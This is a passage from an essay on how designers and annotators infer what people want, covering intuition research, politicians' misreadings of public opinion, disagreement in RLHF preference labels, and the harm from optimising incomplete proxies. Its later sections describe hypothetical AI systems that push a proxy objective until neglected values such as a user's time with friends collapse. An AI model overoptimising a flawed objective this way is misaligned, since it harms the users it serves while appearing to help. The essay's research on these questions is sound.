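His advice to reason more applies only partly here. Reasoning can expose a bad analogy or remind a judge that the other person isn't like her, but it depends on information, just as intuition does. In Eyal and colleagues' experiments, asking the other person helped, but imagining their point of view didn't help overall.

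We can check a judgement about Anna's taste in cafés by asking her, which is a considerable advantage over judgements about what is moral. Lott argues that the evolutionary history of a moral feeling can't show whether the feeling is justified, because that takes reasons, such as some harm that the action does, and people may argue about those reasons indefinitely. But asking is a weaker test in unfamiliar cases, where the person being asked may have no more experience than the judge. Anna knows what she likes in a café but has no special insight into how she would feel about a device that rewrites her tastes.

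Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, consider the choice between aligning AI systems with human preferences, which are psychological facts, and aligning them with what is actually good or right. Many technical proposals take the first approach, and others take the second. Arguments that evolution has distorted our moral sense threaten the second more directly. If you found out that someone had slipped you a pill that makes people believe baobab trees are native to Australia, you should stop trusting that belief. But if a pill gave you a taste for olives, you would still like olives, and a friend who ordered them for you would have judged your preference correctly.

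Dale and Saad also note that people's preferences often have moral content, so the two aims can't be kept fully apart. This matters most when the standard is what people would endorse on reflection. Someone who learns that evolution shaped her loyalty to her own group might decide to care more about outsiders, or might carry on as before. To judge what she would endorse, a designer has to predict how she would respond to an argument she has never heard.

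### Minds unlike our own

Armstrong worries about unfamiliar minds as well as unfamiliar circumstances. He expects the shared mental equipment we use to understand each other to fail if people can modify themselves however they like, or create strange new beings such as AIs or merged human-AI minds. Suppose a man has removed his capacity for boredom and spends a year sorting gravel by colour. His friends will suspect that he is miserable or that somebody is forcing him, because one of these would be true of anyone else they have met. He can tell them that he is happy, but they would be relying on the report of someone who has redesigned his own mind.

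Armstrong considers the universe of *Star Trek* much more typical than seventh-century China, because its aliens are slight variations on modern people, or exaggerations of them, while real people in seventh-century China would have had very different ideas about society, hierarchy and good behaviour. Even they would be highly typical compared with all the minds that could exist. So if a designer imagines a future full of merged minds as modern people with unusual abilities, he may find it deceptively easy to say what they would want.

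How people explain behaviour also varies somewhat between living cultures. Armstrong cites a 1984 study by Joan Miller in which Americans typically explained someone's behaviour by that person's own characteristics, whereas Indians gave more weight to circumstances. This difference can change what a judge infers about a person's values. When Anna walks past the near café to the far one, she may prefer the far one, or she may have heard that the near one is closed. Suppose one judge thinks there is a 10% chance that she has heard this, and another, who looks to circumstances first, thinks the chance is 50%. If everything else is as in the earlier example, and Anna is set on having coffee somewhere, the first judge will be 88% sure that she prefers the far café, but the second only 65%. Both have reasoned correctly from their assumptions, and they will agree if Anna tells them whether she had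 heard that the near café was closed.

Cultural differences of this size are a reason for some care, but they are little evidence that mutual understanding is impossible. Armstrong's prediction about modified minds is more drastic and has less evidence to support it. It follows naturally from his explanation of why we understand each other, but no merged minds exist to test it on.

### How learning can reach beyond past cases

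Railton (2014) argues in *The affective dog and its rational tale* that critics underestimate intuition. He sees emotion as a flexible learning system that keeps updating people's sense of what is worth doing, rather than a set of fixed reactions. If he is right, people can have sensible intuitions about situations they have never encountered.

The argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of learning. In experiments that Greene describes, researchers train a hungry rat to press a lever for food, feed it until it loses interest in eating, and then put it back with the lever. Under some conditions the rat keeps pressing. It has attached a good feeling to the action itself, without any picture of the outcome. Psychologists call this model-free learning. A model-based learner builds something like a map of how its world works, which it can use to find a new way when an old path is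 blocked or the food moves.

Railton (2017), in *Moral Learning*, collects evidence that even rats do much of the second kind. When a rat approaches a fork in a maze it has explored, its mental map becomes active along each path in turn before it chooses. The map becomes active again when the rat rests, including for directions the rat never travelled, and begins to form short cuts it has never taken. Railton argues that people build similar models of the social world, partly by using empathy to simulate other points of view. This fits the experiments on inverse planning well. Someone who understands that Anna weighs her tastes against the effort of walking can predict what she will do on a street neither of them has seen.

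Such learning can also overturn what people grew up believing. Railton's example is the rapid change in American attitudes to same-sex marriage, which he attributes largely to feelings of connection with relatives, friends and colleagues who would once have hidden that they were gay. Greene finds this plausible but thinks the case may be unusual. Gay people are born into families of every outlook, so even hostile families come to know them without choosing to, whereas a white couple with strong racial prejudices won't unexpectedly find that they have a black child. In both accounts, intuitions changed because people had new experiences, which designers lack when they judge a technology in advance.

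Greene's main reply is that an intuition can be flexible while it is forming but rigid when someone uses it. If the rules of English grammar changed overnight, sentences that followed the new rules would sound wrong for a long time, even to someone who had memorised them. But the same person could change her driving route as soon as she heard that a meeting had moved. Greene accepts that some intuitions may rest on unconscious models of the kind Railton describes, but he expects these to be rigid too, because people can't consciously adjust them.

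Greene and Railton disagree less than this exchange suggests. Railton grants that if someone's experience is impoverished, unrepresentative or biased, their responses will be too. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect*, a reply to Railton, argues that a sophisticated learning process doesn't by itself justify philosophers in relying on their intuitions, and that they still need to give reasons for thinking those intuitions trustworthy. The rats' short cuts are impressive, but the rats had already explored the maze, so their success tells us less about unfamiliar situations.

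Quick judgements can also succeed without a rich stock of similar cases. In *Cognitive Miracles*, Butterfill points out that a person who has never seen a cartoon can easily follow how the objects in it move, even though human ancestors presumably had little experience of animated drawings. Fast thinking about moving objects seems to rely on a few rough principles, such as that a moving thing carries an impetus that keeps it going. These principles are false, but they are quick to apply and work on drawn objects as well as real ones. Butterfill's other example, chess, is weaker because expert players have a large stock of similar cases, even if the game is new in evolutionary terms. Kahneman and Klein cite estimates that a master learns 50,000 to 100,000 patterns over years of play.

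Rough principles may extend our judgements about people to unfamiliar situations in the same way. Baker and colleagues' participants readily inferred what the animated aliens wanted by assuming that they would take sensible routes, although the aliens had no real wants for the participants to be right about. The principle that people pursue what they want and avoid needless effort should work with new menus, new cities and most new gadgets. But it treats wants as something a person already has before choosing, so it is a poor guide to a technology that changes what people want.

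### Unfamiliar to whom?

Butterfill's examples suggest that we can't always tell whether a problem is unfamiliar without knowing how the quick judgement works. Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, goes further and argues that philosophers should abandon the concept of unfamiliarity. If a problem were unfamiliar only when we had no relevant experience, no problem would be unfamiliar. Greene calls driving unfamiliar to a learner, but the learner can already track moving objects and judge distances, and has spent years as a passenger. Counting any problem with a new element as unfamiliar would include every problem, since even a doctor treating an ancient disease has a new patient with a particular history and budget. Dale can't find a convincing place to draw the line between these two definitions.

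Familiarity also varies from person to person. Climate change may be an everyday topic for the daughter of climate scientists, while her friend has barely thought about it. Greene could tell people to rely on intuition only when a problem is familiar to them, but Dale doubts that they could follow this advice, since people are poor judges of what goes on in their own minds. Greene also suggests treating practical disagreement as a warning sign when the parties agree on the facts. Dale replies that people disagree about familiar problems too, as when couples who have shared a kitchen for thirty years argue about what to have for dinner. Agreement can also mislead, because people may share an intuition about something none of them has experienced.

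Dale makes a strong case against sorting moral problems into familiar and unfamiliar ones and drawing large philosophical conclusions from the result. The weaker claim that experience matters by degrees still holds. We can't say exactly when a learner becomes an experienced driver, but we would still trust an experienced driver more than someone on her first lesson. Designers can avoid the word "unfamiliar" by asking whether there are valid cues and whether the people judging have ever found out that they were wrong. *Cognitive Miracles* recommends a similar rule from the psychologist Robin Hogarth, who advises trusting an intuition when past experience is representative and comes with plenty of valid feedback, and being careful otherwise.

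Dale's point about variation between people matters here because a situation that is unfamiliar to one person may be familiar to another. A request for help from the daughter of a man with dementia may be new to the programmer who has to decide what a good answer looks like, but a nurse who has worked with such families for twenty years may have seen hundreds like it. In that case, the nurse's intuition deserves more trust than the programmer's, even if both feel equally sure.

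### Inferring values that nobody has shown

The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025) gives the most optimistic reply in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom tonight, even though de Font-Reaulx has never met him or seen how he behaves around scorpions. He reasons that the cousin almost certainly cares about his health, which a scorpion would threaten.

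The cousin's case is an instance of what de Font-Reaulx calls the value generalisation problem. People care about far more outcomes than they ever get the chance to show, so anyone who learns their values from behaviour has to guess the rest. Statistics can help with music, where a streaming service can compare one listener with millions of others. They are no help with an event that has never happened. De Font-Reaulx's solution is that values have a rational structure. We want many things only because they lead to other things, so an observer who knows someone's basic values and beliefs can work out the others. He proposes that the value of an outcome $o$ to a person is

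$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_{i} \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

Here $r(o)$ is the value the outcome $o$ has for its own sake. Each impact term is how much the person thinks $o$ would change the expected value of some further outcome $x_i$.

His example is Miriam, who is deciding whether to have a flu vaccination. Suppose that having flu is worth −100 to her and avoiding it is worth 0. She believes that the vaccine would cut her risk from 20% to 8%, so its impact is −8 − (−20) = 12. If a sore arm from the injection is worth −3, the vaccination is worth 9 to her, and she will want it even if nobody has ever seen her choose a vaccine. If she believed that she was already immune, the impact would be 0, and she would not want the vaccination because it would only give her a sore arm.

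De Font-Reaulx argues that this reasoning extends to unprecedented catastrophes. We can be sure that people don't want an event that would kill nearly everyone, even though they have never shown an attitude to one, because it would destroy almost everything else they care about. This is a substantial reason to think that intuition can work outside past experience. The argument also suggests that an AI system could learn some of the most important human values from quite ordinary ones.

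De Font-Reaulx supports his view with argument and with research on how the brain computes value, but he doesn't test how accurately people or machines make such predictions. His examples are also easy to judge. A scorpion or a global catastrophe is bad for nearly everything the person values, so an observer needn't know how much each thing matters. Predictions are much harder when a technology is good for some of a person's values and bad for others. For example, a pill that ends grief within a week might relieve a recent widow's pain but weaken her attachment to her husband. If the relief is worth 30 to her and an observer puts the loss anywhere from 20 to 40, the pill's net value is between −10 and 10, so the observer can't tell whether she would want it.

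The formula also uses the person's own beliefs, which may be false. De Font-Reaulx asks, but does not answer, whether an AI system should help someone to smoke if he wants to only because he wrongly thinks smoking is nearly harmless. This question would come up often with new technology, since most people would at first have false beliefs about its effects, or none.

A technology that alters desires creates a further difficulty because it changes the numbers in the formula. Suppose the grief pill also makes people stop caring about their attachment to the dead. After taking it, the widow will no longer mind the loss she had worried about, and she will value the pill at 30. An observer who knew all her values before and after could predict both her hesitation and her later gratitude. He would still have to decide which of the two should count when choosing whether to offer her the pill.

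## What changes when a few people judge for millions?

Pooling the judgements of a few people removes the errors each makes alone but leaves the errors they share. The millions they judge for also have less chance to object than a friend or a guest would. Someone who dislikes how a chatbot talks about grief will probably close the window, and the chatbot's designers may never learn why.

Pooling can be powerful when errors are independent, meaning that one person's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. Surrogates in the medical studies were right about patients' wishes 68% of the time. Suppose eleven people are each that accurate on yes-or-no questions about what the public wants, and they decide by majority vote. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least six of them are right is

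$$\sum_{k=6}^{11}\binom{11}{k}(0.68)^k(0.32)^{11-k}\approx 0.90$$

With 101 such judges, the chance is above 99.9%. But if all eleven reason from the same belief about the public, they are all right or all wrong, so their vote is no more accurate than any one judge's.

Most groups fall somewhere in between. Suppose one question in four is misleading, and each judge has a 20% chance of getting a misleading question right and an 84% chance of getting any other question right. Each judge is then right 68% of the time overall. A majority of the eleven gets almost all the ordinary questions right and almost all the misleading ones wrong, so it is right 75% of the time, as a majority of a million judges would be. On a typical misleading question, about nine of the eleven would give the same wrong answer, so their agreement would look reassuring.

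The same is true of numerical estimates. If $b$ is the error that all the judges share and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of their individual errors, the average of $n$ estimates has an expected squared error of

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Adding judges reduces only the error they don't share, so a larger group helps less when more of the error is shared.

### Politicians and their voters

Politicians are a good test because their jobs depend on knowing what many people want. Broockman and Skovron (2017), in *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites*, surveyed about 1,800 American state legislators and candidates in 2014. They asked each politician what percentage of people in their district would agree with various policy statements, then compared the answers with a survey of 56,200 members of the public that used almost the same wording.

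| Policy | Actual support in the average district | Politicians' average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks for all gun sales | 84% | 48% |
| A ban on assault rifles | 57% | 39% |
| Same-sex marriage | 57% | 50% |
| Abortion always allowed as a matter of choice | 55% | 46% |
| Legal status for working illegal immigrants with no felony convictions | 46% | 37% |
| Letting employers and insurers refuse birth control cover on religious grounds | 44% | 47% |
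| Letting police question anyone they suspect of being in the country illegally | 38% | 50% |

On every issue, politicians thought their districts were more conservative than they really were. The estimates in the table are averages over hundreds of politicians, so most of the random error has already cancelled out, and the 36-point gap on background checks is almost entirely error that the politicians shared. This contradicts the argument, made by some political scientists, that such errors would be random and cancel out across a legislature.

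The politicians' estimates rose steadily with actual support from one district to the next, so they could tell a liberal district from a conservative one, but they placed both too far to the right. A designer might likewise know that users prefer one feature to another and still be badly wrong about how many want either.

Broockman and Skovron suspect that politicians heard from an unrepresentative part of the public. In a 2008 survey, Republican citizens were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their House member to express an opinion. They were especially likely to contact fellow Republicans, and Republican politicians accounted for much of the error. In districts where most people supported same-sex marriage, these politicians believed on average that their constituents opposed it by three to one. The evidence for this is suggestive, because contact with politicians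 wasn't randomly assigned. But politicians in earlier decades, when the two parties' supporters were about equally vocal, don't seem to have had the same bias, which fits the explanation.

AI companies also hear more from some users than from others. People who write to complain or press a thumbs-up button may differ from those who don't. Because everyone on a design team reads the same feedback, adding people to the team wouldn't correct the skew.

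In *Inaccurate Politicians*, Walgrave, Jansen and colleagues compared how well politicians and ordinary citizens estimate public support for policies. They interviewed 866 elected representatives in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland, who made more than 10,000 estimates. The politicians did better than random guessing but hardly better than ordinary citizens, and were regularly wrong about which side had the majority. They were just as inaccurate about their own party's voters.

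This is surprising because politicians have much stronger reasons than most people to learn what voters want. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition may explain why it happens. Elections give politicians clear feedback, but the result combines voters' judgments of the whole party, the candidate and the economy. A politician who has misjudged opinion on background checks can keep winning for twenty years without finding out. Product teams can have the same problem when their main feedback is whether total use went up.

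Unelected people who shape policy make a different error. Niskanen Center's *Elites Misperceive the Public* describes research by Alexander Furnas and Tim LaPira on government officials, lobbyists and media figures, who assumed that public opinion was closer to their own views than it was, whatever those views were. Such errors can cancel out in a group with mixed views. Suppose half the public wants chatbots to give long answers. Designers who like long answers estimate the share at 65%, and those who dislike them estimate 35%. A team split evenly between the two averages 50%, which is correct, but a team with nine designers who like long answers for every one who dislikes them averages 62%.

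### Managers who imagine the customer

Designers who worry about imposing their own tastes often try to put themselves in the user's place. *Managerial Empathy Facilitates Egocentric Predictions of Consumer Preferences* (Hattula, Herzog and colleagues, 2014) tested this approach in four studies with 480 experienced marketing managers. The managers first said how much they liked something, such as a product or an advertising campaign. According to Hattula's article for Imperial College London, the researchers then told half of them to describe a typical consumer and imagine that person's reactions. Finally, all the managers predicted what consumers would want.

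The managers who had imagined a consumer relied *more* on their own preferences. Hattula and colleagues think this is because managers are consumers too, so thinking about a shopper reminds them of what they like when they shop. In two of the studies, the researchers also gave the managers market research on typical consumers. The more empathetic the managers were, the less weight they gave it. This may be the more worrying result for AI companies, since it suggests that vividly imagining users can make designers less willing to look at data about actual users.

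The difference in tasks may explain why this result seems to conflict with Eyal and colleagues' finding that taking someone's perspective made people less self-centred. In their violin task, anyone who thought about the girl's position could see exactly what she didn't know. A "typical consumer", like the typical user of a chatbot, has no such definite features, so the manager has to imagine them and can easily draw on his own tastes.

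Projection still works for managers with ordinary tastes, but a company usually can't tell in advance which managers those are. Its managers may also all be unusual in the same way, such as being able to afford the product easily.

Warning managers about projection may help. In the 2014 studies, managers told to keep their own preferences out of their predictions partly succeeded. But the American Marketing Association's *How Marketers Can Make Better Decisions by Avoiding the False Consensus Effect* reports a mixed result from later experiments by three of the same researchers. Trying to suppress their own preferences reduced projection among marketers who were certain of what they liked, but could increase it among those who weren't. Someone choosing the tone of a new kind of AI system may well have no firm preference yet, so the effort could make them project more.

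### How comparisons become a reward

Annotators influence AI systems through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. An annotator sees a user's request and two possible replies, and marks the better one. After collecting many such labels, developers train a second program, the reward model, to give each reply a score. As Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, explain, the usual assumption is that the probability of an annotator choosing reply A over reply B depends only on the difference between their scores:

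$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Developers adjust the reward model until its scores predict the labels as well as possible. They then train the language model to produce replies that score highly, while limiting how much its writing changes. The reward model can score any reply to any request, so it extends the judgements of a fairly small group to conversations no annotator has seen.

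Suppose 75% of annotators choose A. The formula then gives A a lead of $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. Three different groups of annotators could produce this result, and the reward model would learn the same lead from each. In the first, everyone mildly prefers A but chooses B a quarter of the time, depending on mood. In the second, three quarters firmly want A and the rest firmly want B. In the third, half want A and the other half have no preference and toss a coin. Giving everyone A would be reasonable for the first and third groups, but in the second it would fail a quarter of users every time.

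Developers often discard information about disagreement even before this stage. According to *Label from Somewhere* (Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues, 2026), they typically settle disagreements between annotators by majority vote, averaging, or asking an expert to decide. If 30% of annotators dissent on every question, labels chosen by majority vote will not record their dissent.

### Whose preference does a label record?

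A label could record what the annotator would like, what she thinks users would like, or what she thinks the company wants her to say. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets out the assumption behind much of the mathematics, which is that a pair of replies has no true answer, only a share of the population that prefers each, and that a label is a random draw from that population. On this view, annotators give their own preferences and don't have to guess anyone else's.

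Liu and colleagues think that this is too idealised, and add the possibility that an annotator isn't paying attention and picks at random. If 70% of the population prefers A and annotators toss a coin for one label in five, the share choosing A falls to

$$0.8 \times 0.70 + 0.2 \times 0.50 = 0.66$$

This kind of carelessness weakens the signal but never reverses it, so collecting more labels solves most of the problem. Liu and colleagues cite reports that many preference datasets have more than 20% noise, which would be tolerable if all of it were of this kind.

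A label is a random draw from the population's judgments only if annotators are a random sample of the population, and companies don't choose them that way. Buyl and colleagues note that OpenAI selected people to label data partly by how well they agreed with the company's own researchers. This is a natural way to get reliable work, but it also selects annotators who are likely to share the researchers' mistakes. A thousand such annotators may add little to what the researchers already thought. For a 2022 dataset, Anthropic largely let crowd workers use their own intuitions about what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and hoped that variety and the wisdom of crowds would make up for less checking. This keeps the workers' judgments more independent, but each worker may be answering a different question.

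Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, and a third may look for advice that a user can act on. Even if each is consistent, their disagreements are little evidence of how their values differ, and averaging their labels would give a score for something none of them was judging.

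Arzberger and colleagues asked 30 crowd workers to rate the fairness of two advertisements, one for a secretarial job and one for a beauty product, and to explain where their judgements came from. The workers first gave an intuitive rating, then marked the passages that had influenced them, connected these to parts of their own background such as gender or class, and wrote a short explanation. The researchers later interviewed five of them.

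Some workers drew on their own experience, including a woman who had repeatedly faced discrimination while growing up. Others imagined someone else's experience. One man said he had never faced discrimination when applying for a job but could easily imagine how it would feel. He was judging other people's feelings and she was reporting her own, but a rating on a fairness scale doesn't show that difference. One woman wrote that the beauty advertisement's promise of "the flawless fairness you truly deserve" made her feel good because she was unhappy with her skin. Another took it to mean that she wasn't pretty enough.

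Some judgements also changed on reflection. A woman who had called the job advertisement "very fair" later noticed that it required native English speakers, which could exclude fluent bilingual applicants. If values include what people endorse on reflection, her first rating was a poor guide to her values. The study can't show how often this happens, because it was small and had no comparison group. More careful labelling also takes time, as participants spent an average of 32 minutes on a task with only two texts. Some found it upsetting to revisit painful memories, and others wrote almost nothing.

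### When there is no preference to record

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many labels express no stable preference. They draw on an old finding from opinion research that people answer survey questions even when they have no opinion, and may answer differently a few months later. To look for this in AI training data, they searched two datasets for annotators who had rated the same or very similar material more than once. People score chatbots' replies in PRISM and the harmfulness of requests in PluriHarms, both on scales that run to 100. The researchers called two ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points.

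By this test, 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms were inconsistent. One annotator saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with the same short greeting three times and rated the replies 10, 50 and 100. Another gave the maximum harm score to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of the same request.

The 36% figure probably overstates the problem. It covers only seven pairs of requests, and in four of them the researchers judged one request more harmful than the other, so some difference was correct. For the three pairs they considered equivalent, 29% of ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30, which is still a lot given that the same person rated both requests.

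In PRISM, 44 of the inconsistencies involved exactly the same request and reply. Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 of them to the absence of any real preference, as with the greeting, and 14 to preferences that the annotator had constructed on the spot. For example, someone rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four more looked like confusion about the task, and one like a real but unsettled view. To sort the cases this way, the researchers had to decide whether an exchange gives anyone a reason to have a preference, which is itself an intuitive judgement about other people's values.

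Random changes of mind would mostly cancel out in a large dataset. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore put most weight on the finding that less consistent annotators give systematically different ratings. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated harm about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests.

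This shows that the choice of annotators affects the result, but not that the consistent ones are right. An annotator who gives every request 100 is perfectly consistent, so people who see harm everywhere tend to look reliable on this test. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether removing inconsistent annotators, or giving them less weight, would produce better models. They also found that demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a company couldn't avoid it by recruiting a different kind of person.

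Critics could reply that an unstable preference can still be useful. Someone who chooses A three times out of four has a weak preference for A, and a model can learn it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this when the variation comes from weighing real considerations differently. They object when it comes from the wording of a request or the order of the replies, because a model trained on those labels learns to respond to wording and order.

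### Written rules and public input

Developers can rely less on annotators' private standards by writing down how a system should behave. Outsiders can read and criticise written rules more easily than a large set of labels, but someone still has to apply the rules. Buyl and colleagues imagine a user who feels tired and asks a chatbot for help. The developers want the chatbot to be accurate, refer people to experts, and avoid making patients anxious. A list of possible illnesses may be accurate but frightening, while telling the user to relax and get some sleep is calming but could miss something serious. The best reply depends on which principle takes priority, and a list alone doesn't settle that.

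To see how often such conflicts arise, Buyl and colleagues took two public datasets of human comparisons, one from Anthropic and one from Peking University. For each pair of replies, they had GPT-4o decide which reply better followed each of 21 principles from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that gathered principles from the public rather than developers. The principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs. In the rest, they either all favoured the same reply or favoured neither.

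Where the principles favoured the same reply, annotators still chose the other one in 28.9% of cases in Anthropic's dataset and 14–20% in Peking University's. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but that seems too strong, because the annotators had never seen the principles and may have had good reasons that the list left out. GPT-4o may also have misjudged some replies. When the researchers asked language models to choose between the replies in Anthropic's dataset, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went against the supposed consensus in 9.3% of cases and DeepSeek-V3 in 15.6%, while GPT-4o almost never disagreed with its own verdicts. The human figures are therefore better read as measuring how far the labels depart from one reasonable set of rules, as applied by GPT-4o.

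Buyl and colleagues compare annotators to judges, who also apply broad principles to unforeseen cases. A judge's interpretation spreads slowly, and other courts can review it. An annotator gives no reasons, and once developers train a model on her choices, the effects can appear in millions of conversations at once.

Instead of letting their own staff decide, developers can ask members of the public which principles they support, as Collective Constitutional AI did, or ask them to judge particular answers. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes ranking or rating sample answers as a standard method in collective alignment, which tries to base AI behaviour on many people's views. Nearly everyone can support both "be helpful" and "avoid harm", so approval of these principles gives developers little guidance when the two conflict. Rating answers forces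 people to choose, but developers still have to work out the reasons for their choices, and the ratings may be as unstable as those in PRISM.

Public input is most useful for correcting a false picture of what most people think. If the state politicians had seen a good poll on background checks, they could have corrected a 36-point error immediately. This works only if participants resemble the public, and an open invitation may instead attract the same sort of people who write to their representatives.

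### Three ways to misjudge a public

Someone who judges for a large public can be wrong about the average person, overlook how much people differ, or give too little weight to how many people a decision affects. Correcting one of these errors may not correct the others.

Suppose a company is deciding how its chatbot should respond when users describe a bad day, and 60% of users want practical advice while 40% want sympathy. A designer who believes that most users want sympathy is wrong, and a survey would correct her mistake. If she then has the chatbot give everyone advice, she will disappoint 40% of users even though she read the survey correctly. More research into what most users want would not help that 40%. The chatbot could serve nearly everyone by asking which they prefer.

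Insensitivity to numbers is harder to notice. An update might save a little time for each of 100 million users but lead one in 100,000 into a dangerous medical mistake, harming 1,000 people. An annotator who reads 1,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing a case, so she will probably approve the update even if she judges each conversation correctly. Telling her the total may not be enough, because harm to 1,000 people seldom feels a hundred times as bad as harm to ten, a tendency psychologists call scope neglect.

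Comparisons between two replies also don't record how much each person gains or loses. Suppose that out of every 100 users, reply A is better for 60 by 1 point on some scale of well-being, and worse for 40 by 5 points. If annotators resemble the users, 60% of them will choose A, and the reward model will score it higher, even though A leaves the group worse off by 140 points. That total assumes that we can add one person's gains to another's losses, which many philosophers dispute. But counting each choice equally also makes an assumption about how to compare people, because it gives a mild preference the same weight as a serious injury.

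### Where most people agree

The best defence of letting a few people judge for many is that most everyday cases aren't contested. People want a program that runs, a translation that keeps the meaning, and directions to the right station. If each judge is right about such cases 95% of the time, a small team will nearly all agree and will almost always be right, and polling the whole country would add little.

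The evidence partly supports this defence. The 21 principles conflicted in at most a fifth of the pairs that Buyl and colleagues examined, even though both datasets concentrate on safety, where conflict is likely to be more common than in ordinary requests. Four fifths of the repeated or near-identical ratings in PRISM were within 15 points of each other. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves think that annotators probably have stable preferences when one reply is clearly better than another. They expect unstable preferences mainly on political neutrality, emotional support, controversial advice and similar matters, where people weigh several considerations or haven't thought about the question before.

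Designers can therefore rely on their own sense of what people want for much of what an AI system does. But they need a way to tell which cases these are, and a strong feeling that everyone would agree is not enough. The politicians in Broockman and Skovron's survey made the opposite mistake. They thought the public was evenly divided on background checks for gun sales, when 84% of people in the average district supported them, about as much agreement as any political question gets.

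## Why do small errors matter more when a powerful system acts on them?

A small error about what someone wants does more damage when a powerful system acts on it, because the system can keep optimizing its objective long after doing so has stopped helping. A designer who is nearly right about what users want may therefore do great harm with a strong system, even if a weak one with the same objective would do good. The amount of harm also depends on whether anyone can undo the mistake and whether the people affected can still object.

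### An assistant that overlooks friendship

Suppose an AI assistant plans how Maya spends ten free hours a week. She divides them between exercise ($x$ hours) and seeing friends ($y$ hours), and the value of a week to her is

$$V = \ln x + \ln y, \qquad x + y = 10$$

The logarithms mean that each extra hour of either is worth less to her than the hour before. The assistant's designers noticed that people want more exercise but didn't think of friends, so the assistant raises $x$.

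| Hours of exercise | Hours with friends | Value to Maya | Change from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 | +0.45 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | −0.57 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 | −2.78 |

Maya is better off after the assistant moves the first three hours. Anyone who checked then would find her happier and the assistant's score higher, and would probably conclude that the designers understood her. The designers overlooked the same thing in every row. An assistant that could only talk her into one more hour at the gym would do her good, while one with full control of her diary would leave her six minutes a week with her friends. Moving the last 54 minutes does her about five times as much harm as moving the first three hours did good.

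Some errors do much less harm. If the designers had noticed both goods but thought exercise mattered twice as much as friends, an assistant that optimised perfectly would give her 6 hours 40 minutes of exercise and 3 hours 20 minutes with friends. That week is worth 3.10, only 0.12 below the best possible week. A limit also helps. If the assistant could never cut her time with friends below three hours, her week would end up worth 3.04, still better than where she began.

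### When the decline is certain

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version of this result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person values $L$ attributes of the world, and limited resources force trade-offs among them. The designer gives a robot, which can stand for any AI system, a proxy that covers only some of these attributes, and the robot raises the proxy as much as it can. If this process converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value, because any resources still spent on it could have raised the proxy instead.

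This isn't necessarily a disaster, since the lowest possible value may be tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the person's total value falls below any level one cares to name, whichever attributes the proxy includes, if two conditions hold. Changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the set of possible states worth at least $u$ to the person is closed and bounded, for every $u$.) And the neglected attributes must be able to fall far enough. A simpler set of assumptions guarantees the condition about changing the world:

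- the person's total value, and the total use of resources, are each a sum of separate terms, one per attribute;
- raising an attribute always uses up at least some minimum amount of resources per unit;
- the value gained per unit of resources never rises as an attribute grows, and eventually shrinks towards zero.

Maya's week has these features, since an extra hour of exercise is worth about $1/x$ to her.

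The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they put only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy because well-being is extremely hard to measure. If the feed starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, total value rises, levels off and then drops quickly as the system optimizes the proxy. Total value ends below its starting point whichever two attributes the designers choose, so choosing a different pair wouldn't have prevented the loss.

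The theorem applies to a system that optimises one fixed proxy indefinitely, and it doesn't establish when the decline would begin. It also assumes that more of one attribute means less of another. If Maya went running with her friends, more exercise would bring more friendship for a while, and the designers' mistake of leaving out friendship would do no harm until the assistant found a faster way for her to get exercise alone.

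### Wrong assumptions about people

A machine that infers people's values from their behaviour must assume something about how people turn values into actions, and that assumption may be slightly wrong. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study how much an error in that assumption affects the inferred reward. They consider the standard method, which picks the reward function that makes the observed behaviour most likely under the assumption.

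In the worst case, a tiny error in the planner can make the inferred reward function badly wrong. Suppose people choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any assumed planner and any set of observations, Hong and colleagues can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as assumed in every situation and whose most likely actions are the ones observed. Yet the squared distance between this person's true reward function and the inferred one is more than half the largest possible for any two candidate reward functions.

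The construction gives the person a strange habit. Suppose the machine has recorded one press at 0.4137 of full pressure. The imagined driver is enormously more likely to press almost exactly that hard if she is in a hurry, but otherwise she matches the machine's model of her. The range is so narrow that the habit hardly changes her overall behaviour, yet that one press would be overwhelming evidence of hurry to anyone who knew about it. The machine infers something else because its model leaves the habit out. Real people don't have habits designed around a dataset, and Hong and colleagues consider the case unlikely in practice.

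Their more hopeful result assumes that people's choices respond to their values in a regular way. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never turns her towards vanilla. The exact condition is strong log-concavity, and under it

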